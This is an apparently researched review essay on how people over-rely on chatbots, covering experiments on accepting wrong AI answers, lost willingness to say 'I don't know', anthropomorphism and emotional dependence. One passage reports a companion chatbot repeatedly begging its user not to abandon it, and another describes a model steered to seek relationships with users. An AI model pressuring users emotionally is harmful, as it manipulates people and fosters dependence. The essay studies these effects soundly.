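Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem the user is still thinking through. Their experiments used seven puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

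In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they wanted. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because many people reach the same wrong answers by themselves. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. A fairer measure is the accuracy of everyone who had access to the chatbot, whether or not they consulted it. They solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone.

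People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% against 65.3% for those working alone. Some of this 12-point gap was justified, since they solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, but that was only about 5 points more than those working alone. Confidence also did not fall significantly among participants who happened to face more puzzles with wrong advice, although they had more reason to doubt their answers.

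In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants $0.20 for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

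However, participants received payment and feedback together, so the effect of payment alone is unknown. The feedback also revealed the chatbot's mistakes, which everyday users often don't learn about. Paid participants still did worse with wrong advice than with none, solving 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong and 64.2% when it was unavailable.

People were more likely to follow AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test. Shaw and Nave interpret these findings using a theory that treats AI as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Think* that this theory faces significant challenges, and they prefer a different framework, though the measured effects don't depend on which account is right.

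### Fewer "I don't know" answers

People can also avoid errors by admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

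In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 6%. In a close repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested payment, with some participants earning $0.10 for each correct answer, losing $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gaining nor losing by declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

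| Experiment | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people more careful. When they could choose whether to ask for advice, they asked less often if they were paid (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment). People with AI gave more correct answers when paid. In the last two experiments they also declined to answer more often, but still much less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign that it did.

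Unpaid participants with access to the AI gave about a third as many correct answers as those without it, so some must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They were also far more confident. In the second experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

Participants had no way of knowing that the tool was nearly always wrong, yet Marcoccia and colleagues cite its errors as evidence that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Someone who sees a definite answer from a system that is usually right has a reason to answer, and if gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 in the second experiment, so answering made sense given what they believed.

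The belief was badly wrong, since at the average rates in that experiment a paid participant would lose about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it. Over-trust in the AI could explain this even if participants were still as able to notice their own ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt that answering had become easier, or lost the sense of uncertainty that would normally make them pause. They also did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right, in which case answering more often would usually be an improvement.

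### Mistaking an explanation for understanding

One proposed cause of inflated self-assessment is that following a clear explanation feels much like being able to produce it, so people mistake the explanation's fluency for their own understanding. Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this research, that AI can improve what people produce much faster than what they understand, and that people then judge themselves by what they produced.

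There is good evidence that people's sense of how well they understand something can differ from how well they actually understand it. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students in which those who practised mathematics with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than the control group on a later test without it. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from before chatbots in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The evidence that fluency causes this gap is weaker. Koch relies on Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raise confidence without improving judgement, but participants in that study rated the chatbot's answers, not their own understanding.

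Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues tested this more directly by varying how much explanation people saw. Some models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. Participants solved ten law-school problems in one of three groups. The first group saw only the model's answer, the second also saw a short summary of its reasoning, and the third saw the full trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models were right exactly half the time.

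People who saw more explanation did not think they had done better, which is evidence against the idea that people mistake explanations for understanding. The average estimate was 7.9 out of 10 with the answer alone, 8.1 with a summary and 7.9 with the full trace, and these differences were not statistically significant. The actual scores were 6.2, 6.1 and 5.5. People with full traces overestimated the most because they solved fewer problems but gave similar estimates. Even people who saw no explanation overestimated their score by 1.7 points.

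Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as consistent with the fluency account. People who saw traces rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting, and those who gave higher ratings overestimated their scores more. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, trust no longer predicted overestimation. But people gave the ratings at the end of the session, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed it more as a result. The researchers also varied only the explanations and did not manipulate enjoyment, and the estimated indirect effect through enjoyment was small.

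The full-trace group's poor scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-5 shows users only summaries of its reasoning, so this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models were equally accurate on the chosen problems, but their explanations may have differed in clarity as well as length. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the answer. The other two groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5. Adding a summary raised trust and enjoyment but had no significant effect on scores or overestimation.

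Some participants described something like the proposed mechanism. One wrote that the model "guided me step by step" and increased their confidence in choosing the right answer. But most of the results can be explained more simply: people overestimate how often the chatbot is right, and they expect their own scores to be higher as a result.

### Knowing that one relies

People can overrate their score and still know how much they rely on a chatbot. Someone who says "I copied nearly everything, and I think most of it is right" may be mistaken only about the result. In a study of 249 people that Koch cites, those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on AI, rejecting advice they should have accepted.

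Many participants seemed well aware that they were relying on the chatbot. After the first law-school study, Fernandes and colleagues asked people to describe how they had used ChatGPT. From these descriptions, they classed 145 of the 246 (59%) as relying heavily on it. Some of these people wrote that they had "blindly trusted" it or had copied in the questions without examining the answers. On average, the heavy reliers scored 13.0 but thought they had scored 16.8. In the reasoning-trace experiment, about a third of the people who saw full traces described the model as their main source of answers. One said they "just followed exactly what it suggested".

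Shaw, by contrast, told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that he and Nave believe users "often slip into cognitive surrender without realizing". This may well happen in everyday use, but their experiments didn't measure it. They recorded whether people followed the chatbot and how confident they were, and a high confidence rating doesn't show whether someone knows where the answer came from.

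A direct test would compare users' estimates of how many answers they copied with a record of the session. Researchers should also ask users how many of those answers they examined before copying, since people may remember copying an answer more accurately than they remember how carefully they read it.

### Signs in behaviour

An observer may be able to see over-reliance in how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people as they used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how far those errors affected the participants' work.

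They divided the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and looked for groups that went with high or low over-reliance. Several differences emerged:

- When planning the trip, people who over-relied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
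- People who relied less on the chatbot often began by scrolling through the task page with pauses, which the researchers interpret as careful reading.
- In the ranking task, some people who over-relied went back to the chatbot's list for each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Others read the list once and then did the ranking themselves.
- A few people hesitated for a long time, typed and deleted a question to the chatbot, and then accepted its wrong answer anyway.

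The hesitation suggests that users sometimes have doubts that have no effect. In this experiment, asking the chatbot was unlikely to settle those doubts, because the researchers had instructed it to defend its errors.

These patterns cannot yet reliably detect over-reliance. Some are based on very few people, and the researchers chose them from a much larger number of groupings. Copying is also a sign of reliance in general, not only of over-reliance, so a monitor that flagged frequent pasting would wrongly flag many people who use an accurate chatbot for routine work.

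The recordings also don't show that users were unaware of what they were doing. Liu and colleagues asked participants about their strategies and used the replies to help interpret the recordings. One person who over-relied said they had asked for a list of the 15 items and ranked them "according to GPT's list". People are likely to notice that they are pasting a paragraph, but they could still miss an error in it, or not realise that they had skipped the reading that would have revealed the error.

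### Newer models and everyday use

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have surpassed. This matters less for Shaw and Nave, who planted errors in GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues, who planted them in GPT-4, because they studied how people respond to a wrong answer, which a better model doesn't automatically change. It matters more for the film questions, on which Step 3.5 Flash was weaker than other models of its time. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

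The law-school scores depend much more on the model, because the errors were GPT-4o's own. If people copied a newer model that solved 19 of the 20 problems, the same estimates of their own scores would be too low. The reasoning-trace experiment used GPT-5, which newer models have also surpassed. Its participants overestimated themselves partly because the researchers had selected problems that the model often got wrong. None of these experiments shows how often people over-rely on chatbots in ordinary use, where errors are usually rarer.

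The participants were also mostly paid volunteers who spent an hour or so on puzzles, film trivia or exam questions. They had little reason to care about the answers beyond a small payment, and the experiments with bonuses show that even a few cents can change how people use advice. Someone who asks about her own tax return might be more careful. She might also have used the same chatbot for a year, and either learned where it fails or stopped thinking about whether it does. The experiments don't show which is more common, because each lasted only a single session.

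## Noticing that one treats a chatbot as a person

People may over-rely on a chatbot partly because they treat it as a person, and people tend to give a polite, attentive speaker the benefit of the doubt. A user who noticed this tendency in herself could correct for it, but people who sincerely say a chatbot is only a machine sometimes still respond to it as they would to a person.

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words in a message and turning them into a question. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and surely knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum was startled that brief contact with such a simple program could cause what he called delusional thinking in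 normal people. But she may have wanted privacy, as someone writing a diary would, so his story doesn't establish that she was deluded.

### The politeness experiment

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began to test such responses by repeating experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. This work became known as "computers are social actors", and almost all research on chatbots and social robots refers to it, according to Heppner et al. (2024).

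People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks about their own performance than to a third party who asks the same question. The best-known experiment, which *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes in detail, tested whether people show computers the same courtesy.

Each participant worked alone at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented 20 facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then gave a test. Afterwards it displayed the results and messages praising its own performance as a tutor. Half of the participants then rated the session on the same computer, and the other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room.

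People who evaluated a computer on that same computer rated it higher on 20 of the 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less, as expected if they were being polite. The difference also appeared when the comparison group filled in a paper questionnaire, and when the computer spoke instead of displaying text. When the researchers explained what they had predicted, every participant confidently denied having changed an answer to be polite to a computer. All of them used computers daily, and many wrote programs. Reeves and Nass concluded that social responses to computers are automatic and unconscious, and that everyone has them.

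The denials are weaker evidence than they seem. Each person gave only one set of ratings, so nobody could tell which individuals had been generous. If the effect was real, some participants who denied it were wrong, but they could not have known what they would have written on the other computer. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study were in the same position. Some participants may also have suspected they had been polite but felt too foolish to admit it.

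Other early experiments had similar results. According to the review of them in *Talking body*, people rated a computer more positively when the researchers called it a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers.

### Reflective and automatic anthropomorphism

Researchers have disagreed about whether to call these responses anthropomorphism. Nass (1992) did so in *Computers Are Social Actors*, the summary of a talk. In 1996, Reeves and Nass reserved the word for the mistaken belief that an object is human, which they considered rare. Nass and Moon (2000) also rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation and described politeness toward computers as "overlearned" behaviour.

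Distinguishing two kinds of anthropomorphism resolves part of the disagreement. In the reflective kind, someone attributes human qualities to a machine and would stand by this after thinking about it. For example, ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote an article suggesting that the chatbot Claude may be conscious. In the automatic kind, someone responds to a machine in a way that better suits a person, but may not believe it has those qualities. Someone who softens her criticism of a chatbot's poem may say, when asked, that the chatbot has no feelings to hurt.

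Researchers measure reflective anthropomorphism with direct questions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a trial of Replika, averaged 22 ratings. Participants rated how far they agreed that Replika could feel pain or love, plan actions, and be conscious of itself, and they placed it on scales such as "machinelike" to "humanlike". Researchers measure automatic anthropomorphism by comparing behaviour under two conditions, as in the politeness experiment.

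Questionnaires and behavioural measures can both mislead. Some participants in the Replika trial played word games instead of using the chatbot, and gave ratings that Guingrich and Graziano interpret as anthropomorphism of the games. The researchers suggest that these participants may have thought of a game as an opponent. But the questionnaire also included scales such as "apathetic" to "responsive", and someone can call a word game responsive without thinking that it has a mind. When researchers measure behaviour instead, a generous rating shows that something influenced the person, but not that they attributed feelings to the computer.

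### How many people think AI is conscious

Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports the newest figure, from a November 2026 survey of 1,344 US adults. About 17% thought that some current AI systems are sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. More people saw AI as having emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the share had fallen back to its 2021 level. People also reported feeling less socially connected to AI.

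Other surveys give much higher numbers because they ask a different question. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) asked 410 US adults in 2024 to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has" them). Of these adults, 57% chose a number above 1, down from 67% in a similar survey about a year earlier. But the median rating was only 6, so many of the 57% were only declining to rule out consciousness. Participants rated ChatGPT much higher on abilities such as reasoning and memory (59 on average) than on feelings such as fear and happiness (12).

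Heavy users may differ from the public. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) cites a survey in which people more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them. Use may encourage the belief, or people who already see a mind in chatbots may use them more. The national figure didn't rise as chatbots spread, which suggests that use doesn't have a large effect on most people.

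What a chatbot writes also affects whether people judge it to be conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) reports that, in an earlier survey, self-reflection and emotional language influenced these judgements more than apparent knowledge did. However, the same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

Colombatto and colleagues note that whether current AI systems are conscious is still contentious, so none of these surveys shows how many people are mistaken. They do show that most people don't think a chatbot is more than a machine, which is the belief the usual reminder ("it's only a machine") would correct.

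People's stated beliefs about whether a chatbot is conscious are also a poor guide to how much they will rely on it. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to compare the populations of 40 pairs of countries, then offered them advice that was labelled as ChatGPT's but came from earlier participants. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice (−0.10). Those who rated it as more intelligent were much more likely to take it. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a user who is sure a chatbot has no feelings may still over-trust it because she overrates its knowledge.

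### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether talking to a companion chatbot affects people's relationships with other people. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 who finished (78 with Replika and 77 with the games) answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21.

The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and similar matters) or in how much participants thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed small effects.

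Within the Replika group, people who had wanted more company on day 1 anthropomorphized the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.40), while lonelier people did not (0.03). Those who anthropomorphized it more also reported larger effects on their social interactions and close relationships (0.52), mostly for the better. In a statistical model, anthropomorphism accounted for more than half of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism by which chatbots influence people's social lives.

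That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The trial randomized who used Replika, but not how much they anthropomorphized it, so a third factor such as general enthusiasm could have raised both ratings. The word-game players showed a weaker version of the same correlation (0.33), and seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to have improved their friendships. Most importantly, anthropomorphism was unrelated to scores on the social health questionnaire. Either the questionnaire was too coarse to pick up a real change, or people who saw Replika as more humanlike were wrong about how much it had helped them. If they were wrong, they missed the kind of effect that self-monitoring is supposed to reveal.

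Four weeks after the trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had continued using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. The Replika users had not been looking for a companion, and people who download one for company may respond differently.

### Failed replications

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, using the original scripts, and did not find the effect. (CASA is short for "computers are social actors".) If people automatically treat computers as people, the effect should have appeared again.

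| | People | Average rating, same computer | Average rating, different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar's replication | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day mostly used them to write e-mails and documents, so a computer that gave lessons and praised itself was new to them. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* gives some support to this view. It reports that the effect has disappeared among adults aged 18 to 29 but persists among those aged 43 to 51, and attributes the difference to familiarity.

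A simpler possibility is that the original effect was smaller than it looked. With about ten people in each group, only a large difference could reach statistical significance, so a small study that finds an effect is likely to exaggerate it. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2020 study with robots that also did not find the effect.

Heyselaar mentions another explanation, which is consistent with the original theory. People today may assume that all computers are connected, so both groups may have been polite. The ratings fit this, since both groups in 2022 scored about the same as the polite group in the original experiment. But the Dutch students may simply have enjoyed the session more than the Stanford students did thirty years earlier. A paper questionnaire, which the original experiment included but Heyselaar left out,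 would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Other experiments cast doubt on the broader claim that people treat computers and humans alike. Shechtman and Horowitz had all participants converse with the same scripted program but told some that their partner was a person in the next room. Participants behaved differently depending on what they had been told. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or engage an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer. *One size fits all?* (2026) reports that people were less considerate toward robots than toward humans. Knowing that something is a machine therefore changes how people behave, but it can weaken their social response without eliminating it.

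It is uncertain how much of this applies to chatbots. The politeness experiment deliberately used a computer with almost no human touches, which never called itself "I" or used the participant's name. Chatbots do both, and can also joke, apologise and express concern. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that social responses should therefore persist with chatbots, which are also still fairly new. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* closely repeated a 2019 experiment and found that a more human writing style still increased people's sense of a social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original. This is consistent with social responses that are fading but haven't disappeared.

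### Habit, courtesy and pretence

People who respond socially to a chatbot may not have a false belief about it. The simplest explanation is habit. Someone who has typed "please" in thousands of messages to colleagues will probably type it to a chatbot too, because stopping would take more effort. She may also prefer to be courteous to whoever or whatever she is writing to. *Linguistic perspective-taking* mentions a related proposal that people have learned separate habits for dealing with media, so they may not be applying rules meant for humans.

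Reeves and Nass go further, arguing that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person, so people accept what seems real unless they make an effort not to. But their experiments measured ratings and other responses, which a habit could produce as easily as a false belief could. A habit of politeness could also cause practical problems without any false belief. A user who habitually avoids contradicting whoever she is talking to may not challenge a chatbot's weak argument.

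Another explanation is that people knowingly play along. In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, much like a puppet or an actor in a role. A theatre audience can fear for Juliet without believing that the actress is in danger. Similarly, a Replika user could comfort a character who seems sad while knowing that the app is software.

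An anecdote from Reeves and Nass fits both theories. The entertainer Shari Lewis brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, to a hearing in the US Congress and had it make a statement about violence on television. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop. Reeves and Nass take this to show how naturally people accept a puppet as a partner in conversation. Clark and Fischer could reply that the senator was playing along, as people do with puppets, and knew that the opinion was Lewis's.

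Reeves and Nass reject the explanation that participants were pretending, because none of them said so. This is a weak objection, since Reeves and Nass didn't believe participants who said they hadn't been polite. They have a better argument against the explanation that participants were being polite to the programmer. Participants who used two computers assumed that the same programmer was behind both, so politeness to that programmer should have raised the ratings they gave on both machines.

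Pretence is a better explanation for companion apps than for the politeness experiment. Replika presents a character with a name and a personality, while the Stanford computer displayed plain text, with no character to play along with. Pretence also requires users to keep track of what is pretend, and some may lose track. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist, as warning that people who feel connected to a robot "start to think that it's alive, that it cares about them". This may be true of some heavy users, but the national surveys suggest it doesn't describe most people.

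Interviews with heavy users suggest that the same person can play along with a chatbot, have real feelings in response and be aware of both. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws partly on interviews with people who consider themselves to be in a romantic relationship with an AI. One user's chatbot kept begging her not to abandon it, which she found forced and illogical. Sometimes she comforted it. Other times she pressed "regenerate" to get a different reply, but doing so made her feel bad, as if she had ignored what it said.

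Another participant had been using Claude for everyday tasks when it added an acknowledgement to an essay, thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession of love and began a relationship with it. This looks less like pretence, at least at the start, because she treated the line as information about how Claude felt. These cases come from an unusual group, so they don't show how common either experience is. But the user who felt bad about pressing "regenerate" is a counterexample to the view that people are never aware of their social responses.

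### What users are able to notice

That user noticed an action and a feeling, which people can often observe in themselves, as when they catch themselves apologising to a chatbot or hesitating to end a conversation because it would seem rude. People find it much harder to notice that a social response has changed their judgement. Someone who gives a chatbot's essay eight out of ten experiences the score as an opinion about the essay, and can't tell that she would have given the same text six if it had come from a search engine. Few participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues mentioned the warm tone that had made them more likely to agree with the chatbot.

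Asking oneself "do I think this is a person?" is a poor test of over-trust or attachment. Nearly everyone will answer no, including people whose judgement the chatbot's manner has swayed, so the question would miss most of the cases that matter. A user who says "thank you" out of habit may also wrongly conclude that she has been taken in. Reminders that a chatbot is not human have the same limitation, since they address a belief that most users don't hold.

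It is more useful for users to ask whether they would respond differently without the social setting. The politeness experiment suggests they could find out by evaluating the chatbot's advice elsewhere. A user could paste the advice into a plain document, remove the greeting and compliments, and judge it the next day. No one seems to have tested whether this improves people's judgement of chatbots, but it has the advantage that the user only needs to remember that she might be influenced, even if she can't sense it at the time.

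## Noticing emotional attachment and dependence

Attachment should be easier to notice than a chatbot's influence on one's judgement because it involves feelings, such as missing the chatbot or looking forward to the next conversation. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are feeling. Dependence is harder to notice because it shows mainly when someone tries to cut down or loses access. A user who can open the app whenever she likes may never find out whether she could stop.

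### How bonds begin

People often become attached to a chatbot that they started using for something else. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They found that 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of that group had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few had used companion apps.

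A team at Carnegie Mellon University is studying how such relationships develop. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots start seeking social and emotional support from them within a few days, sometimes without intending to. Early warning signs are hard to spot because an unhealthy attachment can build up gradually over many conversations, though this is the reasoning behind the project and not a result of it. The team is now reading court documents from cases of alleged harm, which can show how a relationship escalated but cover only relationships that ended badly.

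An existing bond may also affect how someone sees a new chatbot. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of companion apps talk once a week to a generic chatbot. At first participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week they had begun to see the two similarly. If a generic chatbot can come to seem like a companion that quickly, users may be wrong to credit their bond to their companion's unique personality. The study doesn't show that participants bonded with the generic chatbot, though, because two chatbots can seem alike to someone who is attached to only one of them.

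### Liking and wanting

Psychologists call the pleasure an experience gives "liking" and the drive to seek it again "wanting". The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they like less and less, as can happen with drugs or gambling.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could have this effect. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, and varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship with the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list of numbers, v, called a steering vector, on pairs of replies in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They then added a multiple of v to the model's internal numbers, a, partway through its processing:

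- a′ = a + λv

The multiplier λ controls how friendly the model is. At +1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and took a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Written instructions can also make a model friendlier, but a user can often override them by asking for a different style. Such requests had little effect on the steered model in the researchers' tests. The median model released in 2025 would be at about 0.28 on this scale.

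In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings, from −1 to +1. They also randomized whether the person discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one session with the model and answered a survey about a month later. Counting those who signed up but never started, the two trials involved 3,534 people.

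The table compares the relationship-seeking settings (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the main trial. All ratings used a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) | Little change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell overall, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |
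| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose overall, and faster with relationship-seeking AI |

People with relationship-seeking chatbots found them less engaging as the weeks passed and felt less understood by them, but became sadder when the conversations ended. They also reported more interest in seeking AI companionship in future than people with relationship-avoiding chatbots (by 5.8 points). The rise in sadness came mainly in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the trial doesn't show that people's desire for the chatbots grew steadily. The approaching loss may have revealed a bond that had formed earlier, or participants may have been sorry to end a daily routine.

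Attachment was strongest at a warmth setting of 0.5, and people liked the model less at the warmest setting. Users who watch for excessive warmth may therefore not notice that they are becoming attached to a moderately friendly chatbot.

At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They rated their sadness at 65.6 on average, compared with 35.9 among those who left without saying goodbye. Some may have said goodbye out of politeness, but the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. That would put the share after one session at roughly 28%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People who had used the coldest version of the AI also said goodbye fairly often, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards,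 compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how each person's liking and wanting changed over the month. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the AI, and wanting by how sad they felt when each week's conversations ended.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
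| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of forming a dependency. This overstates the evidence, because the categories reflect only the direction of two trends over four weeks and could include someone whose sadness rose slightly from a very low level. Some people would also fall into this group by coincidence. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual figure is lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

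The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence because the researchers assigned people to them at random. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person wanted the AI more while liking it less. That adds about 4 people in 100 to the roughly 21 in 100 who would have shown this pattern with a relationship-avoiding version. Among people who used a relationship-seeking version and also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11.

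The relationship-seeking versions put participants in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month, and there was no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing. Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Feeling better after a chat is therefore weak evidence that regular use is good for the user.

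How much a user enjoys a chatbot is a poor gauge of how dependent she is on it. If she enjoys it less than she used to, she may wrongly conclude that she is becoming less dependent. Asking herself how she would feel if she couldn't use it tomorrow would be more informative.

The trial did not ask participants to judge their own dependence, so it did not test whether people can detect it. At the end, they reported whether their relationship with the AI had changed and whether they expected to miss it, but a person can miss something without depending on it. The sadness ratings were also self-reports, so people who gave high ratings had noticed that they were sad. They may not have noticed that their sadness was rising while their enjoyment fell, since that would require remembering how they had felt weeks earlier.

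### Time spent and self-reported dependence

Users can also monitor how much time they spend with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who finished averaged 5.3 minutes a day, although one averaged almost 28. Those who spent more time with it reported more emotional dependence at the end, even when the researchers accounted for how dependent they were after the first week. They were also lonelier and socialised less.

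Spending more time with the chatbot may not have caused the dependence. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot (text or one of two voices) and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so growing dependence may have led some people to talk longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports that the researchers recruited 2,539 people, so about three in five did not complete the study. Some may have left because they disliked the chatbot or worried about its effect on them.

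Users can't rule out emotional dependence just because they never discuss their feelings with a chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those told to discuss personal matters reported less dependence than those who could talk about anything. The link between time and dependence was strongest among people given impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

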